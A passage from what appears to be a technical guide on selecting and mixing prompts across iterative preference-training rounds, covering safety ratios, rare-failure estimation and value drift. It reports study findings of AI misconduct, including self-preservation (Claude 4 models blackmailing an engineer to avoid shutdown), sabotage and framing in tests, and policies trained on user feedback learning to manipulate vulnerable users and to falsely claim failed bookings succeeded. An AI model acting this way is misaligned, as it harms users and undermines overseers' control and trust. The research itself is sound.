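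More safety data doesn't reliably help either. Ge and colleagues varied the amount by raising or lowering the scores an answer needed to enter training, and neither safety nor helpfulness rose steadily with the number of examples. I would be wary of any universal ratio. A sensible start is to match each harmful prompt with at least one harmless look-alike, then adjust the ratio after measuring both kinds of error.

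### When later rounds leave harmful prompts out

Harmful answers may become more common if a team finishes its safety work in round one and spends the later rounds on helpfulness. In control runs, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on ordinary benign prompts, with the model's own answers as targets. Nothing in the data encouraged harm, but on a test of plainly harmful requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and to 8.1% with twice as much training. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 8.0% to 10.6% in the shorter run and 16.6% in the longer one. On WildJailbreak, however, the smaller model's rate fell from 20.1% to 11.8% in the shorter run.

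Bai and colleagues collected no new red-teaming data during their five weeks of online rounds, but each week they trained a new model on all the data so far, including 44,000 earlier red-teaming comparisons. Their final assistant still refused harmful requests. A team that instead continues training the previous round's policy lacks this protection unless it replays earlier red-teaming data.

### Requests outside the known categories

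Quotas and seed prompts cover only the harms that someone thought of, though training carries over to other harms to some extent. MART reduced violations by 74% on Anthropic's test, compared with 85% on prompts from its own collection. Zheng and colleagues held out less common types of attack for testing, and the rate of harmful answers to those attacks fell from 16.7% with ordinary RLHF to 10.4% with their full method.

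Other results are weaker. AdvGame reduced Llama's failure rate on DAN only slightly, from 49.3% to 42.0%, while nearly eliminating its failures on WildGuardTest, another safety benchmark. Self-RedTeam trained on single messages, and a multi-turn attacker still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 80% of cases, down from 88%. At production scale, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, trained partly on prompts from a self-play attacker, resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the held-out set.

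Most of these tests change the style of the request or the dataset it comes from. They reveal less about how a policy handles a new subject, such as a request for help stalking someone when the policy was trained on weapons and fraud. The direct test is to leave one category out of training and then evaluate the policy on that category.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance weights are useful for measuring the true average failure rate. Suppose a kind of harmful request makes up one in 10,000 user requests, and the policy gives harmful answers to 20 of 400 test prompts of that kind. Its failure rate on them is 5%, and weighting by their frequency gives one harmful answer per 200,000 user requests. A random test of 20,000 requests would contain about two prompts of that kind and probably no failures.

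If none of the 400 answers is harmful, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75% (the 95% upper confidence bound). For the service with 1,000 such requests a day, that would be seven or eight harmful answers. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users send. Prompts from an adversarial model don't, so they help find failures but give a poor estimate of how often users will encounter them.

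*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) states the general problem as estimating

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

where M(x) is the model's output and C equals 1 if the output has the unwanted property. When the probability is far below 1/n, a sample of n almost always contains no failures, and it can't distinguish one in ten billion from something far rarer.

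Developers can estimate the risk of rare harmful behavior from the probabilities a model assigns to outputs, including outputs it doesn't produce. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely the model is to show the behavior on each test query. It then measures how the risk grows from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, and extends that trend to much larger numbers of queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases, which is accurate enough to separate a negligible risk from a serious one. But if the 900 queries don't include anything like the dangerous request, there may be no trend to extend.

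Other methods break a rare event into steps. If one response in ten reaches the first warning level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, then one in a million reaches the sixth, yet each step is common enough to measure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea during generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They use the model's internal activations to identify unfinished responses that look more likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward them. Their estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from plain sampling.

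*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an underestimate of the failure rate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate can waste effort on a false alarm. The judge also adds errors. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, it will report about 20 failures in a sample of 20,000 even when the policy made none, so someone has to read the flagged answers before the team acts on the number.

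## How the mix of prompts shapes the model's values

For planning a training round, a model's values can be defined as the consistent patterns in what it recommends, refuses and does across situations. Refusing dangerous requests is only one part of this. The definition leaves open whether a language model can hold values as a person does. One answer isn't enough to establish a value, but a model that advises a manager to hide a safety defect and also hides its own failed tests when working as a coding agent shows a pattern of concealing problems.

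Researchers measure different parts of this pattern. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure stances. They collected 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. A question about whether to stop immigration belongs in the set, while a question about the current immigration rate is factual and doesn't. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on topic T is the average of these probabilities:

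$$v(T)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[p(s\,|\,x,y)\big],\qquad s\in\{\text{support},\text{neutral},\text{oppose}\}$$

A model's stances show what it recommends. To test what it does, researchers give it a fictional job with tools and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it misbehaves.

### Which prompts, and which answers

Prompts can influence values by determining which situations come up in training and how often. The labels determine which answer is preferred in each situation. Studies often change both at once, since a safety dataset contains both harmful requests and labels that favor refusing them.

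Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes an experiment that separates the two for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model, each time with answers from a different source. It then tested for three habits that Gemini has after its usual SFT: blackmail in a contrived scenario, disbelief that the year is 2026, and expressions of distress when a user keeps telling it it is wrong.

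Blackmail and date confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers and disappeared when the answers came from Olmo's own training set, so these two habits came mainly from the answers. Distress fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, almost regardless of who had written the answers, so it came from something about Gemini's usual prompts or from Gemini's answers to those particular prompts.

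The team then changed the answers on small groups of prompts. For date confusion, they used the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers on the group and Olmo's on all other prompts produced the habit, and swapping the two removed it. But dropping the group from a set of Gemini answers had almost no effect. The team isn't sure why. The remaining answers may carry milder traces of the same behavior, or the model may learn from them to act like a particular kind of assistant, including that assistant's other habits.

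In an online round, the policy writes its own answers, so removing the prompts that trigger a bad habit will probably leave the habit in place. If those prompts stay in and the judge gives low scores to answers that show the habit, training can correct it, but only if the policy sometimes answers them without the habit. This reasoning is extrapolated from supervised training.

### Ethical dilemmas and agentic misconduct

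*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a prompt mix affected a production model. In tests of fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, rather than to training that accidentally rewarded such behavior. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about misbehaving AI. In one sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

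They first tried to fill the gap with supervised training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Supervised training data | Approximate size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI faces a dilemma like the test, behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Same, with better-reasoned answers | 30 million tokens | 3% |
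| Same, more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| User faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on thousands of near-copies of the test, all showing good behavior, helped surprisingly little. To get better-reasoned answers, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions about honesty or respect for rules while it was answering, then removed the instructions before training. The model behaved acceptably in the training examples with or without the instructions, but it explained more of its ethical reasoning when it had them.

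In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Three million tokens of this data matched 85 million tokens of test-like data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training against the test had not helped. Production models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

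The prompts alone don't explain the drop in misconduct. When Kutasov and colleagues removed the step that revised the prompts from the procedure that produced the advice dataset, misconduct was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure. When they instead removed the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no training. The comparison with the 85 million tokens doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts either, because the answers in the two datasets came from different procedures. It does show that good answers to everyday dilemmas can improve behavior in a very different setting, with a small fraction of the tokens.

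The reinforcement-learning experiment is closer to choosing prompts for an online round. Kutasov and colleagues started with chat prompts in which the user makes a harmful request or tries to get past the model's safeguards, usually with a short system prompt or none. They left the user's message unchanged but added definitions of tools that were never useful for the task. They also wrote longer and more varied system prompts, some written to make the harmful request seem acceptable. When these versions were mixed in, misconduct on the agentic tests fell noticeably faster. The effect was small but significant, and it came from changing the context of the prompts, while the policy wrote its own answers. A team with only 600 harmful or harmful-looking prompts could do the same with little extra work.

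Researchers disagree, even within Anthropic, about how far such gains usually carry over. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. In that study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Both could be right, since each of the ten failures has public benchmarks that the agents could use to improve their methods, and nobody has an equally good benchmark for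 character.

*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) presents an economic model in which a trainer chooses both which situations to train an agent in (the prompts) and what the agent should do there (the answers). The agent follows its training in those situations, shifts its underlying bias partway toward what it was taught, and acts on the new bias everywhere else. In this model, the best training over-corrects. To cure an assistant of flattery, for instance, the trainer would teach it to be blunter than desired on some prompts so that it ends up about right on the others. The trainer should also choose situations for how training on them changes behavior elsewhere, which may mean leaving out some where the agent currently behaves worst.

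If the trainer can cover only a small share of situations, as with any set of 20,000 prompts, choosing situations for their direct benefit is nearly optimal, though over-correction remains essential. These conclusions assume the trainer knows something about how biases generalize. If any pattern of bias is possible, training in one situation has no predictable value in another, and under a more pessimistic objective it can be best not to train at all. Safety training often causes over-refusal, so a team should be cautious about over-correcting based on the theory alone.

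### Training on a mixture of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, held the questions fixed and varied the answers. They took multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and wrote 25 paraphrases of each question used for training. They built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

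The experiment used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and five training paths. One path was SFT alone. The other four followed SFT with DPO, GRPO, DPO then GRPO, or GRPO then DPO. The outcome measure is an agreement score, the number of answers that match the first group's majority divided by the number that match either group's. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers match each group's majority equally often.

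On questions that the training set covered, every path amplified the imbalance, so a set with 70% of its answers from one group produced a model that sided with that group more than 70% of the time. On other questions, the model leaned the same way, but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. Paths that ended in GRPO amplified the imbalance least. Having the model reason before answering brought its agreement score with a group close to that group's share of the training data.

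DPO's loss function helps explain the amplification. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a share q of the preference pairs favors A. The average loss is lowest when σ(margin) = q. Substituting the definition of the margin gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When β is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a modest majority of labels makes the trained policy nearly certain to give the majority's answer. The table shows the probability that the policy answers A.

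| Labels favoring A | Reference model answers A 50% of the time | Reference model answers A 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 2% |
| 40% | 2% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.98% |
| 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also amplified the imbalance, even though its loss is lowest when the policy answers A with probability q.

The middle row of the table, where the labels are evenly split, matters most for a team that wants to correct a lean. In that case, the formula leaves the policy exactly where the reference model was. Liu, Xu and colleagues observed this after giving copies of Llama-3.1-8B different political leans, with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. DPO on a balanced set left each copy close to where it started, and correcting an extreme lean required a clear majority of answers from the other side.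 By contrast, a second round of SFT on a roughly balanced set brought every copy to 0.5. Some training paths that included GRPO could not correct the strongest leans with any mixture.

If a recipe resets the reference model each round, small imbalances can also accumulate. By the same formula, a 51% majority of labels would move an evenly split policy to 60% after one round and to 77% after three. In practice, training stops well short of the optimum in each round, so the drift should be slower.

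Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment shows the effect of rewarding different answers, but gives little evidence about the effect of asking different questions. However, when they used the leaning models as teachers for smaller ones, the students picked up the lean even from training sets that contained no explicit opinion questions, so a team can't keep a model's opinions out of its training by leaving out the prompts that ask for them.

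### Values set before preference optimization

Bhatia and colleagues found that most of a model's stances were in place before preference optimization began. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with SFT on one of two common datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with an assistant, and about 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Alpaca consists of generated tasks, and 67% of its relevant answers are supportive. After training on WildChat, the probability that a 3-billion-parameter Llama gave a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, that probability barely changed, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15 points. The datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

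Preference optimization on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, changed the model's values much less. The table gives the change in the probability of a neutral answer after training on UltraFeedback, in percentage points. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
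| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal or absent. That seems too strong, since neutrality fell in all nine cases, and for climate change the drop under SimPO was more than half as large as the change WildChat caused. But their conclusion is broadly right, and they explain it well. In these datasets, the preferred and rejected answers to a question usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the pairs contain little information about which stance to take.

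To test this, they took 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from the same two datasets and had a large model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each. They then trained models on these pairs, preferring the supportive answer in some runs and the opposing one in others. On immigration, training with the supportive answers preferred raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's probability of a supportive answer by 53 percentage points under DPO and 15 under SimPO. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty. DPO was better at strengthening a stance the model already had than at reversing one.

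The experiment shows that preference optimization can change a model's values when the answers express different ones. But it also changed the prompts, because every prompt concerned one of the 11 topics, while most prompts in the original datasets do not. A run on the same 9,453 prompts with their original answers would show how much of the effect came from concentrating the prompts on those topics.

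(Bhatia and colleagues also found that a smaller β reduced the drift under DPO, the opposite of what the formula for the optimum predicts. A likely reason is that β also scales the gradient, so a policy with a small β may cover less of the distance in a run of fixed length.)

In an online round, the answers being compared come from the policy itself. If the policy almost always takes the same stance on a topic, most prompts on that topic will not give the judge different stances to choose between, just as problems that a policy nearly always solves yield few usable pairs. Asking the policy to argue each side, or taking one answer from another model, would directly produce answers with different stances.

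Two other groups traced different behaviors to the same early stages. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The early and finished versions scored very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families.

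*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of three open models' training. Its three tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, how often it echoes a user's stated opinions, and how often it protects a user's self-image when giving advice. Each cell shows the score after SFT, after preference optimization, and at the end of training.

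| Model | Abandons correct answers (%) | Echoes opinions (%) | Protects self-image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4, 48.0, 42.6 | 91.8, 91.8, 91.7 | 76.6, 74.2, 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5, 63.8, 67.9 | 79.6, 81.8, 93.5 | 83.9, 87.9, 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9, 45.1, 45.7 | 84.8, 92.0, 93.5 | 74.5, 73.7, 74.0 |

Preference optimization raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The largest increase after SFT, almost 12 points, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage rewards checkable answers, so it is surprising that the model became more agreeable about politics and philosophy. This is only one model and one test, but it suggests that a team should measure values even after rounds whose prompts are unrelated to values.

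So if a policy has a strong lean from SFT, a representative mix of prompts in the preference rounds won't remove it. But none of these studies examined a model trained over many rounds on ratings from its own users.

### Who supplies the prompts

The prompts in a round reflect the people who wrote them. For example, about 20 prolific crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early preference data. Users who also rate the answers supply both the prompt and the reward. Companies have good reasons to want such data, since users give a thumbs-up for free and it measures something the companies care about.

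*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the risks in simulation. The researchers wrote prompts for four settings, in which users talk through personal problems, try to book a ticket, ask whether to do something harmful, or discuss politics. The policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, it answered the prompts, and a second model played the users and gave positive or negative feedback. The policy then trained on that feedback with KTO, a relative of DPO that needs only a good or bad label for each response.

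When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, the policy learned it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, and it claimed to have booked tickets when the booking had failed. Similar behavior appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most real users would not reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal-problems experiment with a mixed population. A few users were easily influenced and approved when the assistant encouraged a harmful habit, while the others preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easily influenced, the policy learned to recognize them from how they described themselves. It manipulated them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

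A small share offers little protection because the policy can tell the groups apart, so the best answer to each group doesn't depend on how common the group is, as in the comply-or-refuse example. In a round of 20,000 prompts, 2% is 400, the same as the safety quota discussed earlier. If 400 prompts per round are enough to teach a model to refuse one kind of request, it's no surprise that they can also teach it to exploit one kind of user.

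Williams and colleagues tried to fix this by adding standard safety data to each round, up to 75% of the total, but the harmful behavior barely declined. A plausible reason is that the policy can also tell safety prompts apart from conversations with vulnerable users, so it can learn to behave safely on the safety prompts and still harm those users. The added data did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to notice. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the extra safety data.

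They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of the trip, which a judge is less likely to object to.

These experiments used simulated users, and the prompts for the vulnerable ones implied that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds without such explicit descriptions, but real users may be harder to identify. The study also doesn't show that existing assistants learned to flatter people this way, and measurements by Yang, Zehr and colleagues suggest that much of the sycophancy in open models has other origins. Those models learned from curated preference data, so the measurements don't show what repeated training on user ratings would do.

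Later work supports the assumption that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. Sycophantic answers also increased people's trust in the model. This could change the prompts as well as the ratings, because people who like being flattered may use the assistant more and so write a growing share of the prompts in later rounds, even if the team samples its traffic at random.

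### When selection changes the mix

A team can also change its mix by accident when it selects prompts by score. Suppose it selects and rewrites prompts by their score gaps, as eva does, but uses only the rewrites as the pool for the next round. If kind k makes up a share pₜ(k) of the prompts in round t and has an average gap g_k, its expected share in the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(k)=\frac{p_t(k)\,g_k}{\sum_j p_t(j)\,g_j}$$

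The ratio between two kinds of prompts is therefore multiplied each round by the ratio of their gaps. The table applies this to the 60,000-prompt pool, using invented gaps that stay constant.

| Kind of prompt | Average gap | Original pool | After 1 selection | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and writing | 0.3 | 75% | 61% | 44% | 28% |
| Mathematics and coding | 0.6 | 24% | 39% | 56% | 72% |
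| Harmful or harmful-looking | 0.1 | 1% | 0.27% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

After three selections, a round of 20,000 prompts would contain about three harmful or harmful-looking ones, compared with 200 in a random draw, even though nobody decided to reduce their number. In practice, the drift slows because gaps shrink as the policy improves. Mixing in prompts from the original pool, as eva does, also slows it, but eva's prompts still drifted toward mathematics and coding.

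Counting topics would catch this shift, but selection can also change the balance of preferred answers within a topic. Imagine 1,000 prompts about a disputed policy, where the reward model scores a supportive answer higher on 550 and an opposing answer higher on 450. The team keeps only pairs with a clear gap in score. If the reward model's training data contained more supportive answers, the gaps may be larger when it favors support, so suppose 60% of those pairs pass the filter and 30% of the others do. That leaves 330 pairs for support and 135 against, which raises the share favoring support from 55% to 71%. Topic counts would not reveal this change, because every remaining prompt is on the same topic. Liu, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that training would then amplify the imbalance.

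Some training algorithms change how much each prompt counts, even when no prompts are filtered out. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified opinions less than DPO because its signal weakens once most of the sampled answers agree. If so, most of the training signal comes from questions the policy still answers inconsistently, while those it answers consistently contribute little or nothing, even though the team draws both equally often. This limits amplification, but it also makes an established leaning hard to remove, because the policy rarely produces the answers that would correct it.

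The scores may be wrong about the behavior the team wants to change. When Kutasov and colleagues filtered their test-like dilemmas by the score of Anthropic's preference model, they got more misconduct than the 15% they got with a language model that checked for bad behavior. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging what behavior was appropriate in that setting. Williams and colleagues had a related problem. Their filter removed a large share of the conversations in most settings, but in some of them the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline conversations that passed.

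## Planning and checking a round

Three rounds of 20,000 prompts use up a pool of 60,000, so a team that trains on every prompt can only choose the order. To choose which prompts to train on, it can treat the 20,000 in each round as candidates and use only some of them. The plan below does this for the second round, when there are earlier prompts to replay. Its allocations are illustrative and fit the evidence so far, but nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

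### One round, with counts

1. Remove near-duplicates and any prompt that also appears in a test the team will use. Suppose this removes 2,440 prompts and leaves 43,000 everyday prompts, 14,000 mathematics and coding problems, and 560 harmful or harmful-looking requests.
2. Set aside 1,500 everyday prompts and 500 problems for testing, and write 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless look-alikes for the same purpose.
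3. Sort the remaining prompts by topic and risk, and set a share of the round for each group.
4. Draw 20,000 candidates and sample four responses to each.
5. Select within each group. For everyday prompts, drop roughly the third with the smallest reward spread. For problems, keep those with both right and wrong answers, which is about half if the yield resembles Lanchantin and colleagues'. For harmful requests, favor those that drew at least one harmful answer.
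6. Sample 12 more responses to each selected prompt.
7. Replay 3,000 prompts from the first round, in the same proportions, with 16 new responses to each.
8. Build the preference pairs, count them by group, train, and test before starting the next round.

| Group | Candidates | Selected | Replayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions and writing | 12,800 | 8,200 | 2,050 | 10,250 |
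| Mathematics and coding | 6,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 3,750 |
| Harmful requests | 600 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 600 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| All | 20,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |

The four-response probe uses 80,000 responses, the selected prompts use another 144,000, and replay uses 48,000, for a total of 272,000. This is 15% fewer than the 320,000 in the original recipe. The pool doesn't have enough harmful requests and look-alikes to fill their quotas, so the team has to write about 3,000 more candidates over the three rounds, ideally against the current policy.

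Four responses give only a rough estimate of a problem's difficulty. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, the four responses include both a right and a wrong answer only 34% of the time, so the probe rejects most such problems. Rejected problems should therefore go back into the pool. Some will return as candidates anyway, because three rounds need 18,000 problems and only 13,500 are available.

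### Cheap labels and costly labels

This plan assumes that a reward model or a program can score all 272,000 responses. People then only have to check the reward model, for example with the 1,000 comparisons per round suggested earlier.

If people have to label the training pairs, the team can't afford to score responses just to decide which prompts to use. With a budget of 5,000 comparisons a round, it could use 4,500 for training pairs, with two responses and one comparison per prompt, and 500 to test the new policy. Programs can still check answers to mathematics and coding problems, so the team could probe 3,000 of these problems with four responses each and take about 1,500 training pairs from those responses.

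| | Reward model labels the pairs | People label the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates probed | 20,000 | 3,000 (problems only) |
| Responses for training | 272,000 | 21,000 |
| Automatic scores or checks | 272,000 | 12,000 |
| Human comparisons | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Training pairs, at most | 15,000 | 6,000 |

The 4,500 labeled prompts could be 3,300 everyday prompts, 300 harmful requests, 300 look-alikes and 600 replayed prompts. Within each group, a random draw without near-duplicates is a reasonable default.

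Yang and colleagues argue for choosing response pairs more carefully. In each of three rounds, they generated eight responses per prompt, chose the pair with the smallest gap in implicit reward, and labeled the half of the prompts whose pairs had the smallest gaps. The policy improved in every round, whereas with random pairs it improved for a round or two and then declined. This contradicts Muldrew and colleagues' preference for large gaps, perhaps because Yang and colleagues started from a policy that had already been through DPO. Generating four times as many responses per prompt is affordable when people provide the labels, but a team should test the small-gap rule before relying on it because the evidence is divided.

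### Selecting within groups

Suppose a team has 12 prompts and wants to keep the six with the largest reward spread.

| Group | Reward spread of each prompt | Kept by ranking all 12 | Kept by taking the top two per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyday questions | 0.65, 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 2 |

Ranking the whole pool removes every harmful request because refusals differ less in reward than creative answers do. This difference doesn't mean that harmful requests matter less.

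The same problem arises when selecting data for supervised training. *ICONS* (2025), which selects data for models that handle images and text, finds that pooling raw scores favors tasks whose scores vary more or have skewed averages. One remedy is to standardize the scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, the best prompt in each group would then score 1.34, and a global ranking would keep two from each, but this even split depends on the scores in each group being evenly spaced. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) standardizes scores and then repeatedly adds examples for the tasks its selection has served worst so far. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) takes turns among the tasks, picking the best remaining example for each, and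 reports that this worked better than averaging the scores.

*ICONS* warns that taking turns can give unusual tasks too much weight at the expense of mainstream ones. It's safer to set each task's share deliberately and use scores only to choose prompts within it. Even then, the prompts chosen may not produce useful pairs, since a spread of 0.20 among harmful requests may be just scoring noise.

### What to check before the next round

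The team should run the policies from before and after the round on the same test prompts and count prompts and pairs at each step of the plan.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but held-out quality falls | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Read high-scoring answers, return to an earlier checkpoint, retrain the reward model |
| A group's share shrinks | A filter or a lack of usable pairs is removing it | Set the quota in pairs, and find better responses for that group |
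| The policy refuses more benign requests | Too few look-alikes, or labels that reward any refusal | Add look-alikes and check the labels |
| Responses become less diverse | The policy is settling on a few high-scoring patterns | Strengthen the KL penalty or train for fewer steps |
| Replayed prompts improve but new ones don't | The policy is learning particular prompts | Cut repetition and add new prompts |

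A check of held-out quality should use a measure that the training reward can't directly influence, such as human comparisons, problems with checkable answers or a different judge. It should also track benchmark accuracy and average response length, because win rates can rise while a model loses basic abilities.

Each group's share of a round should be measured in pairs. If harmful requests make up 3.3% of the round's 15,000 prompts but yield only 150 of its 14,000 pairs, their share has fallen to 1.1%.

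Lower diversity is harder to interpret because it can be an improvement, as when a policy that used to comply with a dangerous request half the time now always refuses. The warning is stronger when diversity falls on writing tasks, or when reward spread shrinks across many groups, leaving fewer useful pairs. Shen and colleagues saw the entropy of responses fall continuously during training. They think that repeated rounds can reduce reward hacking, but that the loss of diversity then limits further progress.

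*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds in simulation, with a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. With each round, the learned reward models came closer to the gold standard and the policy exploited their errors less. These gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, though it limited how far the policy could be optimized. A team that sees reward and quality diverge in round two therefore has good reason to retrain the reward model, and perhaps restart the policy, before drawing more prompts.

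Detecting small changes requires a test that distinguishes drift from noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be a false alarm. It also sets in advance how large a change would matter. For example, the team might allow refusals of look-alikes to rise by at most 3 percentage points. If the measured rise is 1 point with a 95% interval from −2 to 4, the increase isn't statistically significant, but the policy still fails the check because a rise above 3 points remains plausible.

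Test prompts also become less reliable as a team uses them to make decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning an evaluation on one set of items and reporting results on another, typically 20 to 30% of the total. The same applies to tuning quotas. Of the 2,000 ordinary test prompts, the team could use 1,500 between rounds and save 500 for testing the final policy.

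### Comparing a selection rule with random selection

To test whether ranking by reward spread helps, the team needs a second run with the same group shares and replay, but with random selection inside each group. If the second run drew from the whole pool, any difference might come from the shares rather than the ranking.

The two runs should also use the same amount of compute. Random selection needs no probe, so 272,000 responses allow 16 for each of 17,000 prompts, compared with 15,000 prompts in the selected run. At 128 pairs per update, the random run could make up to 16 more updates, so matching total GPU time is fairer still. A comparison with equal numbers of training prompts would leave out the compute used to generate the selection rule's 80,000 probe responses, apart from those it reuses.

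Test prompts held out from the pool share its gaps in coverage, so the team needs some test prompts from other sources, such as recent user requests. It also needs a judge that did not label the training pairs.

One run per method is rarely enough to compare selection methods. When Oh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on harmlessness prompts with the Skywork judge, win rates averaged 60.9% with random selection and 61.5% with active selection, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 1.7 points across random seeds. A single run of each could easily have put either method three points ahead. With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection led by almost 19 points and the standard deviations were about one point, so that difference is clearly real.

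If results have a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, a team needs about six runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 35 runs per method. Few teams can run that many, so small gains from a selection rule will usually remain unproven.

### The error in a win rate

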